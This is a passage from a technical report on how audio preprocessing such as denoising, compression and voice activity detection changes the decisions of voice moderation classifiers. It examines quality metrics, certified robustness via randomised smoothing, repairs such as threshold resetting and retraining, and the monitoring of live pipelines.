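Opinion predictors have the same weakness. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) further trained an existing enhancer to raise one predictor's rating. The predicted rating rose by 0.26 points, while PESQ fell by 0.23 and SI-SDR by 6.1 decibels. Word error rates again barely changed. They did not run a listening test, so it is uncertain how the speech sounded to people.

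Checking a second predictor would not have exposed the problem, because the NISQA and UTMOS ratings also rose. The ratings probably rose together because the predictors respond to much the same features. *UrgentMOS* (2026) compared many quality measures on the same recordings and found that most perceptual and learned ones are strongly correlated. Good ratings from three such predictors are therefore much weaker evidence than good results from three independent tests.

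### What a guarantee would need

Suppose a classifier gives a clean recording *x* the score *s*(*x*) and its processed copy *y* the score *s*(*y*), and the threshold is *t*. The decision is certain to stay the same if the score moves by less than its distance from the threshold:

|*s*(*y*) − *s*(*x*)| < |*s*(*x*) − *t*|.

A quality score says nothing about this unless something connects it to the classifier. The missing link is a limit on how fast the classifier's score can change as the audio changes. If *d* is the size of the change in the audio, the team needs a number *L* such that, for every clip,

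|*s*(*y*) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ *L* · *d*.

SI-SDR is the easiest measure to use this way because it converts directly to an error size. At 10 decibels, the error has 0.32 times the amplitude of the speech, so *d* = 0.32. A clip that scores 0.62 is 0.12 above a threshold of 0.50, so the guarantee holds if *L* is below 0.38. If *L* is 2, the error has to be below 0.06, which requires an SI-SDR above 24 decibels. The team would also have to match the loudness of the two copies, because SI-SDR does not measure differences in loudness.

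A clip that scores 0.51 is 0.01 from the threshold. With *L* = 2, it would need an SI-SDR above 46 decibels to guarantee an unchanged decision. Other clips will be even closer to the threshold, so no single limit on the quality score can guarantee unchanged decisions for all clips. A certificate must account for each clip's distance from the threshold or exclude the clips that are too close.

Averaging over a clip can also hide the loss of a single word, which may be the only harmful part. Suppose a denoiser removes a 0.3-second slur from a 15-second clip and leaves everything else untouched. If the speech is equally loud throughout, the missing word holds 2% of the energy, and the SI-SDR is 16.9 decibels, much better than the 10 decibels of the noisy voice commands. Only about 5% of the segments that STOI compares overlap the gap, so STOI would also stay high, at about 0.95, even though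 the violation is gone.

No limit *L* can exist for reference-free measures, because they rate the output without receiving the original and so cannot detect that the words have changed. A generative enhancer could replace "I'll kill you" with a flawless recording of "I'll call you", and the output would deserve the highest possible rating.

Nobody has published a usable value of *L* for a moderation classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain the difficulty in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Limits that apply to a whole neural network tend to be very loose. For example, if each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, multiplying their limits gives a factor of about a million, even if no real input comes close to it. Finding the exact limit near a particular input is intractable for neural networks in general.

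### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by building a new classifier from the old one. Their method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a recording, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the original classifier gives the most common answer with probability *p*A and the next most common with probability *p*B. The new classifier's decision then stays the same for any change to the recording smaller than

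*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding samples in the original and changed audio.

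The formula works because averaging over noise smooths out sudden jumps in the classifier's answers. As the recording changes, Φ⁻¹(*p*A) can fall by at most 1/*σ* for each unit of change, and Φ⁻¹(*p*B) can rise by at most the same amount. The gap between them therefore closes no faster than 2/*σ* per unit. With *σ* = 0.25, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the gap is 2.56 and closes by at most 8 per unit, so the decision is safe for changes up to

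*R* = 2.56 / 8 = 0.32.

This guarantee holds for any classifier and any kind of change, including denoising. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

#### Why the radius is too small

A three-second clip at 16 kHz has 48,000 samples. If its average level (root mean square) is 0.05, its total size is 0.05 × √48,000, or about 11. A processing error 10 decibels below the speech has a size of 3.5, nearly 11 times the certified radius. To fall within the radius, the error would have to be about 31 decibels below the speech. The output of MetricGAN+ on the voice commands had an average SI-SDR of only 4.2 decibels.

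Even the radius of 0.32 is optimistic. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 has five times the amplitude of the speech, so a classifier would be unlikely to give the same answer on 90% of the copies. Quieter noise would make the classifier more consistent, but it would also shrink the radius.

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026), Park, Chaudhari and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that recognised spoken keywords in one-second clips of real speech. At the highest noise level they tested, 34 decibels below the speech, it correctly classified 92.1% of clips and had a certified radius for each of those. But the median certificate covered only errors at least 66 decibels below the speech. An error 10 decibels below the speech has more than 600 times the amplitude of the largest error that certificate covered.

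The method limited the certified radius in that experiment more than the classifier did. Park and colleagues classified 10,000 noisy copies of each clip and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. With those settings, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.2*σ*, even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, and the median clip reached that limit. For the three-second clip above, certifying a radius of 3.5 would require noise with about 22 times the amplitude of the speech.

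The certificate also depends on where the pipeline adds noise. If software adds noise to the waveform and then clips the loudest samples, the certificate covers both the classifier and the clipping. In the keyword test at the lowest noise level, clipping reduced the share of recordings that were both correctly classified and certified from 92.3% to 80.1%. If the software adds noise to a spectrogram instead, the certificate covers changes to the spectrogram and cannot readily be converted into one for changes to the sound.

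A small delay can exceed the radius too, so the team would have to line up the two copies before measuring the error.

Smoothing lowers accuracy and takes more computing time. On a large image collection, Cohen and colleagues needed noise of 0.25 to certify changes of up to 0.5, and the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images. With noise of 1.0, it could certify changes of up to 3.0, but accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% of images were both classified correctly and certified at that distance. Classifying thousands of copies of every clip would also be impractical on a platform with a million hours of speech a day.

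To check whether a processing error is smaller than the certified radius, a platform needs the audio from before and after processing. If it has both copies, it can instead run its ordinary classifier on each and see whether the decision changes.

None of these scores or certificates protects a filter against people who manipulate audio to evade it, and *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security.

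### What quality scores are still good for

Quality scores can narrow a long list of options. A team with 30 codec settings could use STOI or ViSQOL to discard the worst, then measure how often decisions flip with the few that remain. It should first check the score's ranking against measured flip rates for several settings, since a measure that works for codecs may fail for echo cancellers. It should not rely on a score that the enhancer's developers used as a training target.

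Scores can also help a team find examples of flips to study. Among the MetricGAN+ clips, the half with the lower PESQ scores had nearly twice as many flips as the other half. To estimate the flip rate, or an upper limit on it, the team still needs a random sample from both halves.

SI-SDR is useful for checking steps that should leave the audio unchanged, because it reacts to faults that are hard to hear. For example, if a clean file has an unexpectedly low SI-SDR after being re-encoded with the denoiser off, the software may be delaying the audio, clipping it or resampling it badly.

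PESQ and the opinion predictors are still useful for their intended purpose, estimating how speech sounds to people. Players care about the sound of a call, and human moderators need to understand the clips they review. A platform can use quality scores and listening tests to choose an enhancer for those listeners, and choose the audio for its classifier by measuring the classifier's decisions.

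## Choosing, repairing and monitoring the pipeline

When preprocessing changes too many decisions, the repair that takes the fewest resources is to give the classifier the audio from before the harmful step. If that is impossible or makes decisions worse, a team can weaken the processing, reset the threshold, retrain the classifier or run it on several copies of each clip. These options take progressively more resources. Resetting the threshold or retraining the classifier also cannot recover a word that the processing has deleted.

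### Classify the unprocessed audio

A platform can send players the denoised audio and give its classifier the audio before denoising. If the denoiser runs on the server, the platform only needs to change the routing. If it runs on the speaker's phone, the app must either upload a second stream, at 16 to 20 kilobits per second for ordinary Opus speech, or leave the denoising to the listeners' devices.

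Most of the evidence on speech recognition favours leaving ordinary background noise in the audio. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, denoising noisy voice commands more than doubled the flip rate. In the *best practices* for its speech recognition service, Google Cloud advises customers to turn off noise reduction and automatic gain control. Google designed the service for noisy audio, and noise reduction typically makes it less accurate.

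*Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested six enhancers on noisy read speech. All six improved PESQ, STOI and SI-SDR, but only MossFormerGAN lowered Whisper's word error rate, from 6.54% to 6.05%. MetricGAN+ raised it to 10.59%.

Echo is the main exception, because cancelling it roughly halved the flip rate for voice commands. The classifier should therefore receive the audio after echo cancellation but before denoising. A browser app can request the two separately, but on Android a single audio source can turn on both. Very loud noise may also justify enhancement, since SEGAN greatly reduced a fake-speech detector's errors in heavy cafeteria noise.

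The choice also depends on the classifier's training data. Roblox trained its classifier on chat audio that the company had already processed, so removing that processing could change the classifier's decisions. Audio that hasn't been denoised also carries more of what other people in the room are saying, which a platform may not want to collect.

### Weaken the enhancement

If the classifier has to receive enhanced audio, the team can turn the enhancer down. Huo and colleagues did this without retraining anything. In each cell of the short-time spectrum, the enhancers they studied multiply the strength of the sound by a gain *A* and shift its phase by an angle *φ*. The researchers scaled the two corrections separately:

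new gain = *A*^*α*, new phase shift = *γφ*.

Both *α* and *γ* run from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). A gain of 0.2 makes a faint "f" 14 decibels quieter. With *α* = 0.25, the gain becomes 0.67, and the "f" loses only 3.5 decibels.

The table shows word error rates when the researchers changed only the strength, not the phase. The best value of *α* is in brackets.

| Recordings | Enhancer | Recogniser | No correction | Best strength | Full strength |
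|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | FRCRN | wav2vec 2.0 | 17.13% | 10.20% (0.85) | 10.42% |
| Noisy | FRCRN | Whisper | 6.44% | 5.57% (0.25) | 6.46% |
| Noisy | MossFormerGAN | wav2vec 2.0 | 17.15% | 9.43% (0.60) | 9.56% |
| Noisy | MossFormerGAN | Whisper | 6.50% | 5.27% (0.30) | 5.69% |
| Noisy and reverberant | FRCRN | wav2vec 2.0 | 56.52% | 51.61% (0.70) | 51.71% |
| Noisy and reverberant | FRCRN | Whisper | 24.02% | 23.97% (0.10) | 25.80% |

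On the same audio, wav2vec 2.0 needed strong enhancement and Whisper needed weak, so a setting that suits one recogniser can be wrong for its replacement. Correcting the phase gave no consistent benefit, and with FRCRN it tended to raise errors at each recogniser's best enhancement strength.

Huo and colleagues picked these best values using the test recordings, so a team should expect slightly smaller gains and choose its own setting on separate labelled clips. The best strength also varies between recordings, and picking it for each one with hindsight would have cut Whisper's error rate with FRCRN on the noisy recordings from 5.57% to 3.74%.

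A team without access to the enhancer's gains can instead mix some of the original audio back into the output, as Ochiai and colleagues did. Mixing can also partly restore a sound that the enhancer deleted. Adjusting the enhancer's strength cannot do this, because a gain of 0 stays 0 at any strength above zero. *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends* (2026) uses a small neural network to set the proportions for each recording from differences in energy and spectrum between the original and enhanced audio. *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR* (2026) warns against setting the proportions from the quality of the noisy recording alone, because that ignores how badly the enhancer has damaged the speech.

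All these results are for transcription. A moderation team can run the same test at a few strengths, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and count lost and gained flags instead of word errors.

### Reset the threshold

Processing can shift a classifier's scores without much changing their order, and a new threshold corrects for the shift. A team that wants a 1% false positive rate, as Roblox does, can process and score a sample of harmless clips, then set the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. With 10,000 clips, the resulting rate is accurate to within about 0.2 percentage points. The clips can come from ordinary chat, but people need to listen to the highest-scoring ones and remove any that are harmful, because these would push the threshold up.

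The best test of this repair comes from stuttering detection. Pattanayak and colleagues used 8,000 three-second podcast clips in which listeners had marked five kinds of stutter. They trained simple classifiers on features that the speech model WavLM extracted from the published audio, then tested them on other episodes.

They then ran the test clips through a simulated chain of denoising, loudness normalisation, Opus compression at 16 kilobits per second and voice activity detection. The chain removed 47% of the audio. It hurt the detection of blocks most, in which a speaker gets stuck and may make no sound.

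The researchers tried two repairs. One kept the classifier and chose a new threshold on separate processed clips. The other trained a new classifier on processed audio and then chose a threshold for it. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Kind of stutter | Original audio | Processed | Processed, new threshold | Processed, retrained | Original audio, new threshold |
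|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.638 | 0.465 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.668 |
| Sound repetitions | 0.659 | 0.570 | 0.579 | 0.595 | 0.657 |
| Word repetitions | 0.645 | 0.573 | 0.607 | 0.636 | 0.643 |
| Prolonged sounds | 0.624 | 0.594 | 0.604 | 0.594 | 0.618 |
| Interjections ("um") | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.740 | 0.757 |

For blocks, the new threshold recovered 95% of the loss, and retraining did no better. But a new threshold also raised the score on the original audio, to 0.668, and the recovery was 81% when measured against that score. For sound repetitions, the new threshold hardly helped. The repaired scores have no confidence intervals, so the small differences between the two repairs may be due to chance.

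### What a repaired F1 score can hide

The repaired score for blocks looks better than it is. Listeners had marked a block in 3,670 of the 8,000 clips, or 45.9%. A detector that simply flagged every clip would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.459, so its score would be

F1 = 2 × 0.459 × 1 / (0.459 + 1) = 0.629.

Both repaired detectors have almost exactly that F1 score, so F1 cannot distinguish them from a detector that flags everything, although they may not have done so.

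ROC-AUC reveals the loss. It is the probability that a randomly chosen clip with a block scores higher than a randomly chosen clip without one, so guessing gives 0.5. Moving the threshold does not change ROC-AUC, because the clips stay ranked in the same order.

| Kind of stutter | Original audio | Processed | Processed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.724 | 0.620 | 0.633 |
| Sound repetitions | 0.844 | 0.761 | 0.789 |
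| Word repetitions | 0.851 | 0.823 | 0.841 |
| Prolonged sounds | 0.789 | 0.757 | 0.755 |
| Interjections | 0.866 | 0.846 | 0.849 |

Retraining recovered about an eighth of the lost ranking quality for blocks and nearly two-thirds for word repetitions. The processing had probably removed much of the evidence for blocks, since a voice activity detector can mistake a silent block for an ordinary pause.

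Such a loss matters more in moderation, where harmful clips are rare and a platform cannot flag nearly half of all speech. Suppose a platform flags 1% of harmless clips, and the scores of harmful and harmless clips follow bell curves of equal width. A classifier with a ROC-AUC of 0.724 would then catch about 7% of harmful clips. One with 0.620 would catch about 3%, even after the platform reset the threshold to keep false flags at 1%. A team should therefore compare recall at a fixed rate of false flags, not F1 on a balanced test set.

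Pattanayak and colleagues also tested the steps separately. The table shows how much each one lowered block detection, in percentage points.

| Step | Fall in F1, old threshold | Fall in F1, new threshold | Fall in ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kilobits per second | 0.5 | None | 0.2 |
| Denoising | 10.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Voice activity detection | 12.0 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Deleting as much audio at random | 1.1 | 2.1 | 6.2 |

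At the old threshold, denoising and voice activity detection looked about equally harmful, but denoising did most of its damage by shifting scores, while voice activity detection lost more information. Random deletion barely changed F1 at the old threshold but greatly reduced ranking quality.

Before any repair, the detector mostly missed blocks rather than falsely detecting them. In a separate test on podcasts not used in its training, the chain lowered the detector's recall from 0.718 to 0.383 but its precision only from 0.622 to 0.555. A moderation classifier that behaved this way would mainly produce missed-harm flips. The losses may be larger or smaller in a real app, because the researchers simulated the chain and the podcasts may already have gone through other processing.

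### Retrain on processed audio

Retraining helps most when a classifier has learned to associate signs of processing with a particular label. For example, the fake-speech detector classified most restored human recordings as fake until its training data included restored speech. Retraining needs few new labels because a team can run its existing labelled clips through the processing.

In *GLAD*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a fake-speech detector with a deliberately harsh cleaning step they call sanitising. In 35% of the genuine training clips, they filtered out most of the sound below 2 kHz and silenced the quietest parts, but kept the label "genuine". To test the detector, they sanitised 500 genuine clips and compared its decisions before and after.

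| Detector | Accepted before sanitising | Accepted after sanitising | Flips from genuine to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without sanitised clips | 498 | 278 | 221 |
| Trained with sanitised clips | 499 | 500 | 0 |

The sanitising happens only in training, so it adds nothing to the detector's 21 milliseconds per clip. The test is a best case, however, because the 500 clips came from the training collection and were processed in the same way as in training. The processing also raised Whisper's word error rate on these clips from 1.4% to 3.7%.

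Sanitising only genuine clips may also have taught the detector to treat sanitised speech as genuine. In another test, Zhao and colleagues sanitised the genuine clips and added noise to the fake ones, and the equal error rate on one test set fell from 1.81% to 0.02%. The genuine and fake clips were therefore easier to tell apart after these changes than before. If the detector does treat sanitised speech as genuine, someone could sanitise a fake clip to make it pass.

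Training on too much processed audio can ruin a classifier. When the researchers sanitised every genuine training clip, the equal error rate on one set of ordinary recordings rose from 1.3% to 43.2%. When they left 5% of those clips unprocessed, it rose to only 2.9%.

Amiri and colleagues found a similar weakness in their emotion classifiers. When each emotion had its own background noise, classifiers trained only on denoised clips correctly classified about 31% of clean clips, compared with 59.3% for a classifier trained on clean speech.

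To break the link between noise and emotion, the researchers added the background noise of the other three emotions to each training clip. When the noise had a hundredth of the speech's power, accuracy was 48.0% on noisy clips and 47.8% on clean ones, so the classifier no longer benefited from the background. However, it was less accurate than one trained on clean speech. The method worked less well with louder noise because the researchers had to estimate the noise from pauses.

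A moderation team should apply each kind of processing to equal shares of the harmful and harmless training clips, and leave some of both unprocessed. It may also have to retrain the classifier when the denoiser changes, since a speech recogniser that Ochiai and colleagues trained on one denoiser's output made many more errors on another's.

### Train for matching outputs

Ordinary retraining teaches the classifier the right label for each copy of a clip. Consistency training also penalises it for scoring the two copies differently. If *s*(*x*) is the score of the unprocessed clip and *s*(*y*) the score of the processed one, the training error could be

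error = label error on both copies + *λ*(*s*(*y*) − *s*(*x*))²,

where *λ* sets the importance of agreement. The label error is essential, because a classifier that gave every clip the same score would agree with itself perfectly.

*EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate version for models that answer questions about audio. One copy of the model stayed unchanged and received clean audio, while a second copy received the same audio with added noise. Training pulled the second copy's predictions towards those of the first, with an extra reward for agreement only when the answer was correct.

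The researchers tested Qwen2.5-Omni on 3,600 questions about speech, music and other sounds, with noise ten times as powerful as the audio.

| Training | Accuracy on noisy audio | Accuracy on clean audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.33% | 76.56% |
| Ordinary training on noisy audio | 60.31% | 76.56% |
| EchoDistill | 62.94% | 77.56% |

Training with EchoDistill corrected 297 answers on the noisy audio but made 167 correct answers wrong, so a team would need to repeat its paired test after such training. Denoising the audio was not a substitute for this training, since three denoisers changed the untrained model's average accuracy by between −2.9 and +0.2 points.

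The benefit was small for two other models, at 0.2 and 0.9 points. For Qwen2.5-Omni, it disappeared in milder noise. On a smaller set of 1,200 questions, the model gained 6.0 points in the loudest noise and 1.2 when noise and audio were equally powerful, but lost 1.3 when the noise had a tenth of the audio's power. The benefit also did not reliably carry over to codecs, filtering, clipping or reverberation, where accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 points, which may be due to chance.

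The method needs no extra computing when the model is in use, but training took 14,397 pairs of clean and noisy recordings and more computing than usual. Luo and colleagues did not train on pairs of unprocessed and denoised audio. A moderation team would need such pairs, made with its own denoiser and codec, because robustness to noise did not transfer to other kinds of damage.

### Run the classifier more than once

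A team that cannot retrain a classifier can run it on several altered copies of each clip and combine the results by vote. Bedmutha and colleagues did this with SenseVoiceSmall and 200 clips of breathing, coughing, crying, laughing and sneezing.

| Copies used | Accuracy | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 63.5% | 0.18 s |
| Original and two with shifted pitch | 70.5% | 0.68 s |
| Original and eight altered copies | 73.0% | 1.92 s |
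| Extra copies only after certain first answers | 71.5% | 0.48 s |

Using extra copies only after certain answers, such as "unknown", gave most of the benefit with a quarter of the computation that nine copies required. Voting also raised accuracy on a second dataset, from 40.7% to 48.1%, and with a stronger model, Qwen2-Audio, from 91.5% to 94.5%. These tests did not involve speech. In a child-safety filter, shifting the pitch could remove the cue the filter depends on. For example, lowering a child's voice by two semitones from 260 Hz brings it to 232 Hz, closer to a woman's.

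A platform can also classify just two copies of each clip, one unprocessed and one processed, and send the clip to reviewers if the decisions differ. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 clips, the denoiser changed 10,000 decisions, 2,000 of them on harmful clips. Reviewers would find harm in one in five of the clips they received, compared with one in 100 in ordinary chat.

At Roblox's scale, a day's speech fills about 260 million 15-second segments. If decisions differed on 1% of them, reviewers would receive 2.6 million clips a day. Human review is therefore realistic only for a sample or for the most serious categories.

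Automatically flagging a clip when either copy scores above the threshold avoids the reviews but adds false flags. In the example, this rule would catch the same 8,000 harmful clips as scoring the unprocessed audio alone, but would raise false flags from 9,900 to 13,900. Scoring both copies is worthwhile only if each reveals harmful clips that the other misses.

Comparing predictions across copies of a clip also misses errors that the copies share. Bedmutha and colleagues compared predictions on 200 original clips with predictions on copies raised in pitch by two semitones. The predictions differed on 60 clips, and the original prediction was wrong on 31 of these. The original prediction was also wrong on 42 of the 140 clips where the two agreed.

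### A decision procedure

Before testing, the team should decide how many lost flags and how many new false flags it will accept. It can then work through these steps and stop when the results are good enough:

1. Run the paired test with each processing step switched on and off, and count lost and gained flags separately for harmful and harmless clips.
2. Remove any step that makes decisions worse from the classifier's copy of the audio. Keep echo cancellation unless the test shows that it does harm.
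3. If a harmful step has to stay, try it at several strengths.
4. Reset the threshold on processed harmless clips, then compare recall with the recall on unprocessed audio at the same rate of false flags.
5. If recall is still too low, retrain on a mixture of processed and unprocessed clips. Consistency training is worth trying if paired recordings are available.
6. If a serious category still loses too many clips, classify both copies for that category and review the disagreements.

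The team should test its final choice on speakers it has not used in any of these steps. If the results still miss the limits, the processing is not safe to use with that classifier.

### Monitoring live audio

Live audio has no clean reference, so a platform cannot measure its flip rate directly. Reference-free quality scores are nearly useless as a substitute. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, even AECMOS, a score designed for echo cancellation, correlated with flips at only −0.08. The paper suggests the recogniser's confidence, or the stability of the transcript under paraphrase, as possible warning signs, but does not test either. Confidence may miss the worst cases, because a recogniser can assign high confidence to a fluent sentence that nobody said.

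The platform should record how it processed each clip. A useful record includes the versions of the app, denoiser, speech detector and classifier, the microphone mode, the codec and bitrate, the sample rate, the threshold, and the number of seconds removed as silence. If the number of flagged clips suddenly falls, the platform can use these records to check whether the fall affects only one phone model or began with a particular update.

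A fixed set of paired recordings can catch many faults before release. The team reruns it whenever any part of the pipeline changes, including a supplier's model, and compares each decision with the one made before the change. Huo and colleagues recommend repeating their test of enhancement strength whenever the recogniser, the enhancer or the kind of audio changes. The fixed set must stay out of the training data. The team should add new recordings as slang and devices change, but report results on the original set separately so that they remain comparable.

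The fixed set cannot cover every voice and room, so the platform should also classify a random sample of live clips twice, before and after processing. In the earlier example, a sample of 10,000 clips would contain about 100 changed decisions. About 60 of those clips would lose a flag, and 20 of those 60 would be harmful. People can listen to all 100 and judge which decision was right. The check covers only processing done after the platform receives the audio, unless the app also uploads a sample from before its own processing. It also requires storing extra recordings, some of children, so the platform needs a lawful basis for keeping them and should delete them soon after review.

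Flag rates take less work to monitor because the platform already has them. In the example, flags fell from 17,900 to 15,900 per million clips, a drop far larger than the random variation of about 260 either way. For a phone model with 10,000 clips a day, the same change would reduce daily flags from 179 to 159, which is within normal daily variation. An alarm for small groups therefore has to combine flag counts from several days.

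Some faults leave the number of flags unchanged but show up in other rates. Denoising the voice commands raised the share of decisions in the catch-all category for greetings from 2.0% to 6.8%, and the share in the catch-all category for odd remarks from 5.2% to 13.4%. An operator could have noticed both changes without a clean reference. A moderation team can watch the share of flags in each category, the distribution of scores, and the number of empty transcripts and stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching."

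Flag rates also change for reasons unrelated to audio, such as a school holiday or a new game. To isolate the effect of an update, the platform can give it to a random half of users and compare the two halves over the same days. If flags fall in the updated half without explanation, the team should restore the old version before looking for the cause, because harmful clips would otherwise continue to pass during the investigation.
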